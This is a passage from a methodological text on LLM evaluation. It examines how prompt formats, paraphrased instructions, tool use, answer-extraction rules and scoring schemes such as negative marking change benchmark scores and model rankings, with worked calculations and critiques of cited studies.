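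On one task, LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points between its best and worst prompt formats. Across 53 tasks, several models, and prompts with one or five worked examples, the median spread among ten random formats was 7.5 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between formats, so two formats picked at random would differ by just under three points on average, which is as large as many gaps on leaderboards.

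The formats also changed the order of models. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B were at least two points apart under one format, a second format reversed their order by at least two points 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. This is the model-by-procedure interaction, and the researchers concluded that formats may not be good or bad in themselves. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, on a set of older language tasks, different models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets.

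### Paraphrased instructions

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues changed the wording of instructions but not their layout. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write paraphrases and removed the bad ones by hand, which left about 240 per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard. They then tested up to 16 open models on 100 questions per paraphrase.

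Kendall's *W* measures how well the templates agree on the order of models. It is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen BIG-bench Hard tasks. In 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. *W* is better evidence than these extreme pairs because it uses all the templates, while the most extreme of more than 10,000 pairs per task will disagree strongly partly by chance.

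Small edits to a prompt sometimes changed scores greatly. When an instruction to create a word without a given letter ended in a colon instead of a full stop, one model's accuracy rose from 4% to 65%. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by an average of 28 points and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

These were small models, and BIG-bench Hard was scored by exact match with the expected text. The researchers had added an example of the required answer format to every BIG-bench Hard template, and the rankings agreed better there than on LMENTRY. Some of the reordering may therefore have come from models failing to produce the expected format, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways too.

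### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. For the four open models, they scored multiple-choice questions in two ways. Likelihood scoring takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what the model writes. In the other method, a second language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one.

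The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Likelihood or rule-based scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy across the twelve templates had a standard deviation of 28 points with likelihood scoring but only 0.5 points with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is inconsistent with the 0.5 figure because twelve scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.) A judge isn't always necessary, since on MATH a rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

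The case is weaker on GPQA Diamond. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 means the order often changed by more than one swap. The correlation rises to 0.90 when the ranking includes the three proprietary models, probably because they are so far ahead of the open ones that no template can change their position relative to the rest. A high correlation across models that differ widely in ability is therefore weak evidence about whether templates can reorder models with similar scores.

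Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found the same kind of artifact in their own work. When they asked five small models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their scorer expected the output, or its last line, to begin with the correct letter, and answers with written reasoning often didn't. Changing only the scorer recovered most of the lost accuracy. The first scores alone would have made these models look extremely sensitive to the prompt.

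An average score can also stay stable while results on many individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all twelve templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of the questions. The paper's agreement statistic implies that, on average, two templates gave different results on at most about 16% of questions. If those changes were independent, the score on the full 198 questions would vary with a standard deviation of only about two points, because most gains and losses cancel.

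Such changes affect an overall score much like the noise between repeated runs, and adding questions reduces their effect. They matter more to someone who needs a correct answer to one particular question. *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, found a similar pattern. Three of its weaker models scored about the same on original and rewritten problems, but solved both versions of a problem noticeably less often than either score would suggest. Because the study rewrote the problems themselves, its result reflects the models' robustness as well as the evaluation procedure.

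### Frontier models and harmless changes

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project, offers the least reassuring evidence on newer models. The researchers altered the prompts of well-known benchmarks in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged, and report that average performance fell by as much as about 21%. For each kind of change, the table shows the drop in points from the normal prompt to the worst variant of that kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

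| Model | Typos and other word-level noise | Padding around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
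| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Most of the first column does not measure procedural robustness. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, which no reasonable evaluator would do to a benchmark. Paraphrasing the questions also changes the items. Padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text, does change the template. It lowered the two frontier models' scores by less than two points and Llama 3.1 8B's by more than 21.

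Taking the worst variant in each group exaggerates even these figures. Suppose three kinds of padding have no effect on a 200-question benchmark, but any two runs disagree on 10% of the questions by chance. The worst of the three padded scores would still average about 1.3 points below the normal score. The bias is smaller on larger benchmarks, but it could account for much of a one- or two-point drop.

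Romanou and colleagues also divide the variance in right-or-wrong results into a part due to differences between items and a part due to changes within an item when the prompt changes:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

The second part made up about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. But the researchers ran each variant only once, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ also includes any random variation between runs. In Miller's example from the previous section, chance would put about two thirds of the variance in $V_{\text{prompt}}$ even if the template had no effect. The researchers therefore call their figure an upper bound. Random variation is probably a smaller problem for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero. For every model, though, the figure combines the effects of typos and template changes.

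Among the six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, counting even one swap between neighbours. Word-level noise lowered all six models' scores by 7 to 9.5 points, and two forms of it, split words and extra spaces around punctuation, left the order largely intact, with rank correlations of about 0.9. Padding lowered scores by 5 to 22 points, and with quotation marks or line breaks the correlation fell to about 0.65. Word-level noise mostly shifted every score by a similar amount, while the effect of padding varied more by model, so a change that looks trivial can disrupt a ranking more than one that makes the questions hard to read.

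### Evidence that the effect is small

The models in *Brittlebench* gave an answer letter with little or no written reasoning. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models that reason at length before they answer, using 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt only posed the question, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third allowed only a single letter as the reply. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three prompts.

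Ku also ran equivalence tests, like those Srinivasan and Menzies used for agents, with a margin of two points.

| Model | Question only | Expert role and method | Letter only | Equivalence tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 |
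| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 |

The strongest models had almost no room to improve. GPT-5 missed only about a dozen questions with the first prompt, so another prompt could have raised its score by at most 1.2 points. A bad prompt could still have lowered its score. None of those tested did, but three prompts on nearly solved questions give limited evidence of how prompts affect scores on harder questions.

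The small models' failures don't show that these models are sensitive to the prompt either. To pass on all 1,037 questions, a model must have a 90% interval for the difference between its scores under two prompts that lies within two points of zero. Even if the two scores were the same, the interval would be too wide once the model's results differed between prompts on more than about 15% of the questions. A model that gets 57% right and answers partly at random will easily exceed that.

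GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so with one run per prompt the limit would be about 3% of them. Epoch AI's test of prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, in which scores ranged from 74% to 80%, therefore can't settle the question.

A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight models with its own independent results. All but one of the published scores came from the models' developers, and the other came from an outside evaluator. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's to 2.8 points above, and none of the differences was significant.

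The significance tests are weak because Epoch AI's standard errors were two to three points, so a real difference of four or five points could have gone undetected. The small size of the observed gaps is better evidence. These gaps reflect the combined effect of any differences in template, sampling settings and model access between the published and independent runs. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were slightly higher than Epoch AI's, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

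### Templates that change how a model works

Templates still have large effects when they change what a model does before it answers, most clearly when they change whether it reasons in writing. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin et al., 2025) compared five prompting methods on seven benchmarks with six models. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculations from patients' notes, the standard prompt gave 34.0% for o3 Mini, a reasoning model, and 21.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without its reasoning mode. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, o3 Mini's score barely changed, at 34.2%, while Claude's rose to 35.3%, which erased the gap.

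Asking models to reason raised average accuracy across all models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%. Two methods that automatically searched for better instructions and examples raised it only to 66.3%. On tests like these, an evaluator probably gains more from making sure every model can reason than from refining the wording.

Models also sometimes reason when the template tells them not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy 29 open models gained when asked to think step by step rather than give the final answer alone. Two templates drawn at random put 92% to 96% of model pairs in the same order by this gain, but rewording the one sentence that asked for the final answer reversed 13% of pairs on GSM8K.

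The reason was that the wording changed how often the models worked through the problem, even when asked for only the final answer. Under the researchers' standard version of that request, an average of 43% of GSM8K answers were longer than 16 tokens, with a range of 0% to 100% across models. To prevent models from working through the problem, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model 16 tokens later. The same rewordings then reversed only 1% of pairs.

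The effect isn't confined to small models. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, still wrote long answers to 79% of a set of competition problems. Its gain from step-by-step reasoning was 2.7 points when the researchers asked for a direct answer and 16.0 when they forced one. A better scorer wouldn't remove this difference, because the model behaves differently under the two instructions.

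Short classification tasks are another exception. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the sentence that the model had to classify, putting the instruction before the text and asking for the answer afterwards. All five of their main models did worse on both a news-topic task and a film-review task, by 6 to 47 points. On the film reviews, Gemma-3-4B fell from a narrow first place at 92% to fourth at 49%, while Phi-4-mini lost only 6 points and took the lead. The same change had no consistent effect on two reasoning benchmarks. The researchers suggest that models may try to continue a short sentence instead of classifying it when it stands apart from its instruction, but they didn't test this. Among the ten models they compared, which had between 1 and 7.6 billion parameters, larger models were not reliably more stable.

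### Whether the model calls a tool

When models have tools, a template can also affect the score by changing whether a model uses them. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open models the same questions under five wordings, with and without tools. One question asked for the number of heavy atoms in a molecule, which a program could count exactly. Qwen3-8B called the program under four of the wordings and answered correctly. Under the fifth, it counted the atoms itself and got the wrong answer.

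If a model calls a tool in a share *c* of its attempts, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = a_0 + c\,(a_1 - a_0),$$

where $a_1$ is its accuracy in attempts with a call and $a_0$ its accuracy in attempts without one. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it calls the tool and 45% of the time when it doesn't. If a new wording lowers its call rate from 95% to 50%, its accuracy falls from 95% to about 72%, although the tool is as reliable as before. Another model that always calls the tool would lose nothing, so the gap between the two would change by 24 points.

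To measure this, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between two models under each wording, then took the spread between the largest and smallest differences. On the molecule questions, the median spread was 17 points when models chose whether to call a tool, and 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's output. With tools, 4 of the 15 pairs of models changed order, with each model leading by more than five points under at least one wording. No pair did so when the models reasoned without tools. Instructions to give only the answer tended to discourage tool calls. Under one such wording, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 called a tool in at most 3% of attempts, compared with at least 61% under the others.

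The instability also depended on how models called tools. The main experiment required them to write calls as plain text. When three models used their built-in calling format instead, they called a tool on every molecule question under every wording, and the extra instability disappeared. It persisted for some models on financial tables and mathematics, where a tool supplies only part of the solution. The models were fairly small and only five wordings were tested, but the mechanism applies to any agent that decides when to use a tool. Epoch AI likewise reports that prompts affect scores much more on agent benchmarks than on simple question sets. In agent benchmarks, the prompt is one part of the scaffold, which also affects scores in many other ways.

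### One template, an average, a range or the best

An evaluator who has tested several templates must decide how to summarise the results. In this invented example, which model looks better depends on the summary used.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 80% | 84% |
| Template 2 | 79% | 80% |
| Template 3 | 78% | 70% |
| Template 4 | 77% | 62% |
| Average | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Range | 3 points | 22 points |
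| Best | 80% | 84% |

Testing models with a single template shows which one does better with that template. This is enough for a company whose product will always use that template, or for someone comparing a new model with published results, provided the template used for those results is available. It doesn't support a general claim that one model is better than another, however many questions the benchmark has.

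An average over several templates shows which model does better across the kinds of template tested. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers presenting a new model. If templates are like random draws and move the gap between two models with a standard deviation of three points, averaging over nine of them reduces this part of the error to one point. But nine light rewordings by the same person are a narrower sample than this calculation assumes, and they may all share the same flaw.

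**A range** shows how much the score depends on the template. In the example, it shows that B can do badly. But the range grows as an evaluator adds templates. For scores that follow a bell curve, it averages about three standard deviations with ten templates and five with a hundred, so a range is hard to interpret without the number of templates. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that going from five wordings to ten nearly tripled the range for typical pairs of models using tools on the molecule questions.

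Percentiles don't have this problem, because the score that 95% of templates exceed means the same thing however many templates an evaluator tests. A full test of 100 templates on 1,000 questions takes 100,000 answers, but *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) describes a method that aims to estimate the whole distribution from less than 5% of them, about as many as five single-template runs. The low end of the distribution is especially relevant to safety tests, where one template that elicits harmful behaviour may matter more than the average.

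**Each model's best score** shows what the model can do for someone willing to tune the prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers building a specific application. They also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best and average scores. In the example, A gets 0.79 and B gets 0.76. Models that are both strong and consistent do well on the combined score, but it is harder to interpret than the best and average scores themselves.

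The best score across many templates is also the easiest to inflate, because the highest score is partly luck, as it is when someone publishes the best of ten runs. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang et al., 2026) ranked 20 prompts for three small models on five random subsets of each of two benchmarks. Even with 200 questions per subset, the prompt that ranked first most often did so in only one to three of the five subsets. Bad prompts were easy to identify, but the order among the good ones was mostly noise.

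Aali and colleagues found that rankings changed on five of their seven benchmarks when each model used its best of five prompting methods. Some of those changes are probably due to luck, since the researchers picked the highest of five test scores for each model. The remedy is to choose each model's template on one set of questions and report its score on another, with the same number of candidate templates for every model.

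## Answer extraction and scoring rules

After a model responds to a prompt, the harness checks whether the response counts as correct. It makes a scoring error when it rejects a response that meets the evaluator's definition of success or accepts one that doesn't. Evaluators can find these errors by reading the outputs, and then fix them. Reading the outputs can't settle disagreements about the definition itself, such as whether declining to answer should score higher than a wrong guess, because those are choices about what to reward.

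### One question, four methods

The examples below use an MMLU question from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, but the probabilities are invented. The question asks how glucose is transported into the muscle cell. The correct answer is that protein transporters called GLUT4 carry it in (A). The wrong options are that it enters only when insulin is present (B), through hexokinase (C), or through monocarboxylic acid transporters (D).

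The harness can skip the written response and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. Suppose the correct answer is A and the model would write "The answer is A." Almost all of its probability goes to the word "The", which leaves perhaps 1% for A and 2% for B, so the harness picks B and marks the model wrong. A model can also earn a point for an answer it would not have written. Hugging Face describes one that would have written "Zygote" but earned the point because it ranked the correct letter above the other three.

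A letter can also correspond to several tokens, such as one with a leading space and one without, and a harness that checks only one may miss much of the probability. For true-or-false questions, *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) solves this by adding up the probabilities of five spellings of "True" and comparing the total with that for "False".

Another method compares the likelihood of each option's full text. For an option *y* with ℓ tokens after prompt *x*, the harness computes

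$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Every extra token lowers an option's total log-probability, so long options are at a disadvantage. If the correct option, A, has nine tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, its total is −8.1. If option C has four tokens averaging −1.6, its total is −6.4, and the harness wrongly picks C. Dividing by the number of tokens fixes this example, and *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) normalises for length for this reason. But a long wrong option full of predictable words may then score highest. *PalmX 2025* (2025) avoids the length problem by scoring only the option letters.

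The harness can instead let the model write a response and search it for a pattern. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five patterns that its harness tries in order. The first takes whatever letter follows "answer" and a space or colon. As printed, it would turn "The answer is A" into "i", the first letter of "is". The study uses these patterns only as a backup for a language model that extracts the answer. Such extractors can be accurate. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a check of 100 extractions found one clear error and one ambiguous case.

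The fourth method checks whether the written response is equivalent to the correct answer. It can accept "via GLUT4 transporters" without an option letter, or "18.0" where the key has "18". A rule-based checker still rejects wordings that its author didn't foresee, such as "through the GLUT4 carrier protein". A language model used as a judge would probably accept that wording, but such judges make other errors.

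### Three scores for the same outputs

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B once on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and scored the same outputs with each of three extraction rules.

| Rule for finding the answer | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrases such as "answer is", or a closing equals sign, before falling back to the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

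The rule that looked loosest did worst because its patterns also matched intermediate steps in the arithmetic. The marker rule missed final values that came later or elsewhere in the response. Verma doesn't establish which score is right, but the highest is probably the closest, because a wrong solution rarely ends on the correct number.

A rule's name isn't enough to identify it either. The book calls the marker rule "strict", but elsewhere in it Verma reports a "strict" accuracy of 92.04% for the same model, problems and output limit, about four points higher than under the marker rule. A different prompt or a different version of the rule could explain the gap.

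Evaluators also have to decide how to score a response when the harness finds no answer in it. *PetriBench* (2026) counts it as wrong. *ABCD* (2026) tries several extraction patterns and, if they all fail, picks an option at random, which is correct a tenth of the time on a ten-option question. In its tests, the first pattern worked on more than 95% of outputs for most models but on only 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models. Without the later patterns, those two would have lost far more points than the others.

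### Errors that change the ranking

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured these errors for 36 open models on 15 tasks. They asked every model to end with "Final answer:" and scored the responses with patterns adapted from lm-evaluation-harness. They then compared the results with labels from a large language model, which agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. The table splits each model's change in accuracy into the part caused by answers the patterns couldn't find and the part caused by answers they found but judged incorrectly.

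| Model and type of task | Change in accuracy (points) | Answer not found | Answer found but misjudged | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, mathematics | −10.8 | −1.1 | −9.7 | Up 0.4 |
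| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | Down 2.1 |

How much a scoring error changes a ranking depends on how unevenly it affects the models, not on its average size. On mathematics, Gemma-3 27B lost almost 11 points but kept its rank, because most of the models in the published results lost between 5 and 15. Llama-3 70B lost 30 points and fell 13 places.

The harness found an answer in nearly all of Qwen-3 32B's multiple-choice responses but still marked many correct ones wrong, so checking whether it found an answer isn't enough. This can happen when a model writes the option's text after the letter and the scorer accepts only the letter. The label errors are far too few to explain a loss of 24 points. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports a similar case, where pattern matching ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B on MMLU but human graders ranked Qwen higher.

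### Reading the wrong token

The scoring method also has to suit the prompt format. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four configurations. When the model wrote its answer inside a chat template, it scored 77.20% without worked examples and 75.20% with five. It scored 75.80% when the harness used a plain-text prompt with five examples and compared the likelihoods of the options. These differences are small enough to be sampling noise. But the model scored only 21.10% in the fourth configuration, where the harness put the question in a chat template and read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply.

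A chat template marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Chat models often start a reply with an ordinary sentence or with their reasoning, so the first token may not be a letter. The harness was comparing the small probabilities left for the four letters, which were a poor guide to what the model would have answered. The score is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. This could happen if those probabilities mostly favoured one letter, since the score would then depend on how often that letter is correct.

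Scoring the first token instead of the written answer changed accuracy by 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Verma did not isolate the cause of these differences. If two models had the Llama and Mistral gaps but their written answers were equally accurate, scoring the first token would make them look 11 points apart. No single correction can fix such scores, but reading a few dozen outputs from each model would reveal the problem.

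### The 2023 dispute over MMLU

A similar mismatch caused a public dispute in 2023, when users noticed that LLaMA-65B scored much lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in the paper that introduced it. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, found three versions of MMLU in use. The benchmark's original code compared the likelihoods of the four letters. Stanford's HELM evaluation library required the model to generate the correct letter. The leaderboard used the version in EleutherAI's harness, which compared the likelihoods of the full answers, meaning the letter plus the option's text.

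| Model | Letter likelihood | Generated letter | Full-answer likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B ranked third of these five models by either letter method but first by full-answer likelihood. The templates also differed slightly, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap.

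The two weakest models in the table scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter, but 33% and 35% when scored by the likelihood of the full answer text. They probably knew something about the subjects but couldn't reliably connect an answer to its letter. Full-answer likelihood therefore partly measured something different from the letter test, and it was a mistake to compare its results with scores from the other methods under the same name.

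EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original implementation, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. By 2024, HELM was publishing its own MMLU results for major models (Stanford CRFM, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, 2024). HELM scores the answer letter that a model generates, uses the same five worked examples per subject for every model, and publishes the raw prompts and predictions.

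### Different wordings of the same answer

Open-ended answers can be mis-scored in more ways. DROP, a reading test, uses two scoring rules. Exact match requires the response to have the same text as the reference after light clean-up. Token-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the response's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the response). If the response and the reference each have two words and share one, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

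In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) rewrote answers that had received full credit, changing only the spelling convention or the order of a date. Exact match fell from 100% to 33.3%, and F1 to 77.2%. The reordered dates kept full F1 because they contained the same words, but the respelled answers lost an average of 45.7 F1 points because F1 counts "colour" and "color" as different words.

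The test had only twelve pairs of answers, and the researchers wrote the variants, so it shows that the rules have a flaw but not how much that flaw lowers real models' scores. The effect is probably small for a model that follows American conventions and larger for one that doesn't.

They also tested 33 pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its scoring rule accepts a response if it is more similar to a correct reference answer than to any incorrect one. Rewriting the answers lowered their similarity to the closest correct reference from 97.0 to 69.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases. Exact matching would have rejected all 33 rewritten answers, but the TruthfulQA rule still accepted 97.0% of them, the same share as before rewriting.

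### When the two scores disagree

In the study of Indian financial regulation described earlier, Pall scored the same outputs from twelve models twice, once by strict matching and once with a small language model, phi4-mini, as judge. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked tenth under strict matching and first under the judge.

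DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ranked last under strict matching, at 75.1%, and seventh under the judge. A third rule accepted an answer if either strict matching or the judge did. Under this rule, the model tied for first with one other model, at 98.0%, because the judge accepted 93 of the 99 strict-matching rejections it reviewed. The rule can only raise strict-matching scores, since the judge cannot overturn an answer that strict matching accepted.

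One part of the strict scorer accepts a response if it contains exactly the same numbers as the reference. A response that shows its calculation can fail this test, although the prompt asked models to show their steps. However, Pall found that response length did not predict which failures the judge would reverse, after accounting for task type and model.

Some of the reordering is probably noise. The judge's scores ranged only from 87.2% to 94.8%, and the standard error of one score on 406 questions is about 1.5 points. The models also had different output limits. In a rerun with equal limits, DeepSeek's strict score rose by 10.6 points, while the scores of the other ten models in the rerun changed by at most 4.2 points.

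Pall argues that the strict score is still the right one for a company whose software can only read answers in a fixed format. A correct answer is useless to that company if the software rejects it. But someone who wants to know whether a model understands the regulations should not count those rejections as failures. The evaluator must therefore decide what counts as success before anyone can say whether the scorer made an error. *EuroLLM-22B* recommends testing formatting separately so that it doesn't affect the scores for other skills.

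### Guessing and abstaining

Plain accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that doesn't know should therefore always guess. Negative marking removes this advantage by subtracting 1/(*n* − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with *n* options. A blind guess then earns nothing on average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\times 1 \;-\; \frac{n-1}{n}\times\frac{1}{n-1} = 0.$$

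The penalty can reverse the order of two models, as in this invented test of 100 questions with four options each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it knows | 60 | 64 |
| Lucky guesses | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong guesses | 30 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 36 |
| Plain accuracy | 70% | 64% |
| Points with a penalty of 1/3 | 60 | 64 |

Model A leads on accuracy only because it guesses. If B also guessed on its 36 unknown questions, it would get about 9 right and lead with 73%. The instructions should therefore tell models how the evaluator will score them, because under plain accuracy a model that abstains misses points it could get by guessing.

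This penalty doesn't encourage much caution. For a penalty of *k* points, a model that is right with probability *p* gains on average from answering if

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With a penalty of *k* = 1/3 for a wrong answer, answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more than 25% likely to be correct, so even slight knowledge makes answering worthwhile. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 75%. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in the intended use.

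### Other ways to award credit

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares plain accuracy with six schemes from educational testing, using 31 models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table shows how closely each scheme's ranking agreed with that of plain accuracy on ARC. Rewording the prompt without changing the scheme gave a rank correlation of 0.93.

| Scheme | Rule | Rank correlation with accuracy |
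|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based marking | Low confidence earns 1 or 0, medium 2 or −2, high 3 or −6 | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 1 if right, −1/(*n* − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Probability allocation | Rewards putting a high probability on the correct option | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1), with *r* options left when the model succeeds | 0.86 |
| Elimination | Share of wrong options ruled out, or 0 if the correct one is ruled out | 0.80 |
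| Elimination with penalties | Points for each wrong option ruled out and a deduction for ruling out the correct one | 0.80 |

Confidence-based marking rewards a model for stating confidence that matches its chance of being right. A model that is right with probability *p* scores on average *p* points at low confidence, 4*p* − 2 at medium and 9*p* − 6 at high. Its average score is therefore highest if it chooses medium when *p* is between two thirds and 80%, and high when *p* is above 80%.

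Neither confidence-based nor negative marking changed the ARC ranking more than rewording the prompt did. This makes sense because models rarely abstained on the easier benchmarks. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Qwen3-235B Instruct beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on accuracy, 52.5% to 42.7%, but lost under negative marking, 38.1 to 43.2. Haiku must have answered more questions correctly under the new instructions, because its score rose slightly and negative marking can never raise the score of a fixed set of answers. The penalty alone therefore can't explain the reversal.

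Some of the larger changes in rank look like scoring errors. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.5% of the ARC questions correctly but scored exactly zero when asked to allocate probabilities. It almost certainly didn't put all its probability on wrong options 1,000 times, so the harness probably failed to parse its responses. GLM-4.6 fell from 14th place to 30th under the same scheme, perhaps partly for the same reason. That drop alone accounts for more than a third of the lost agreement with the ranking by accuracy. Evaluators should check that every model can produce the required format before they interpret a new scheme as a test of calibration.

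Answer-until-correct scoring gives partial credit for later attempts. With four options, a model earns 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 points for finding the right answer on its first, second, third or fourth attempt. Random guessing averages 0.5 points, compared with 0.25 under accuracy, so the two scores aren't comparable. Unlike in pass@k, the attempts are not independent, because the harness shows the model which options were wrong after each failure. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5.2 ranked 18th by accuracy but 3rd under this scheme.

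Of the schemes tested, answering until correct often agreed best with the models' ranks on LLM Arena, where users vote for the responses they prefer. This supports using the scheme to predict user preferences, but doesn't show that it measures knowledge better. It also used a median of 45,695 input tokens on SuperGPQA, compared with 1,602 for plain accuracy.

### All-or-nothing scores and sudden jumps

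A scoring rule can also change how progress looks over time. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring.

Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

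$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L,$$

while the expected number of wrong tokens, which is roughly the token edit distance, is *L*(1 − *p*). The independence assumption is false for real models, as the researchers acknowledge, but the formula gives curves of about the right shape.

| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
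| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 2.0 |
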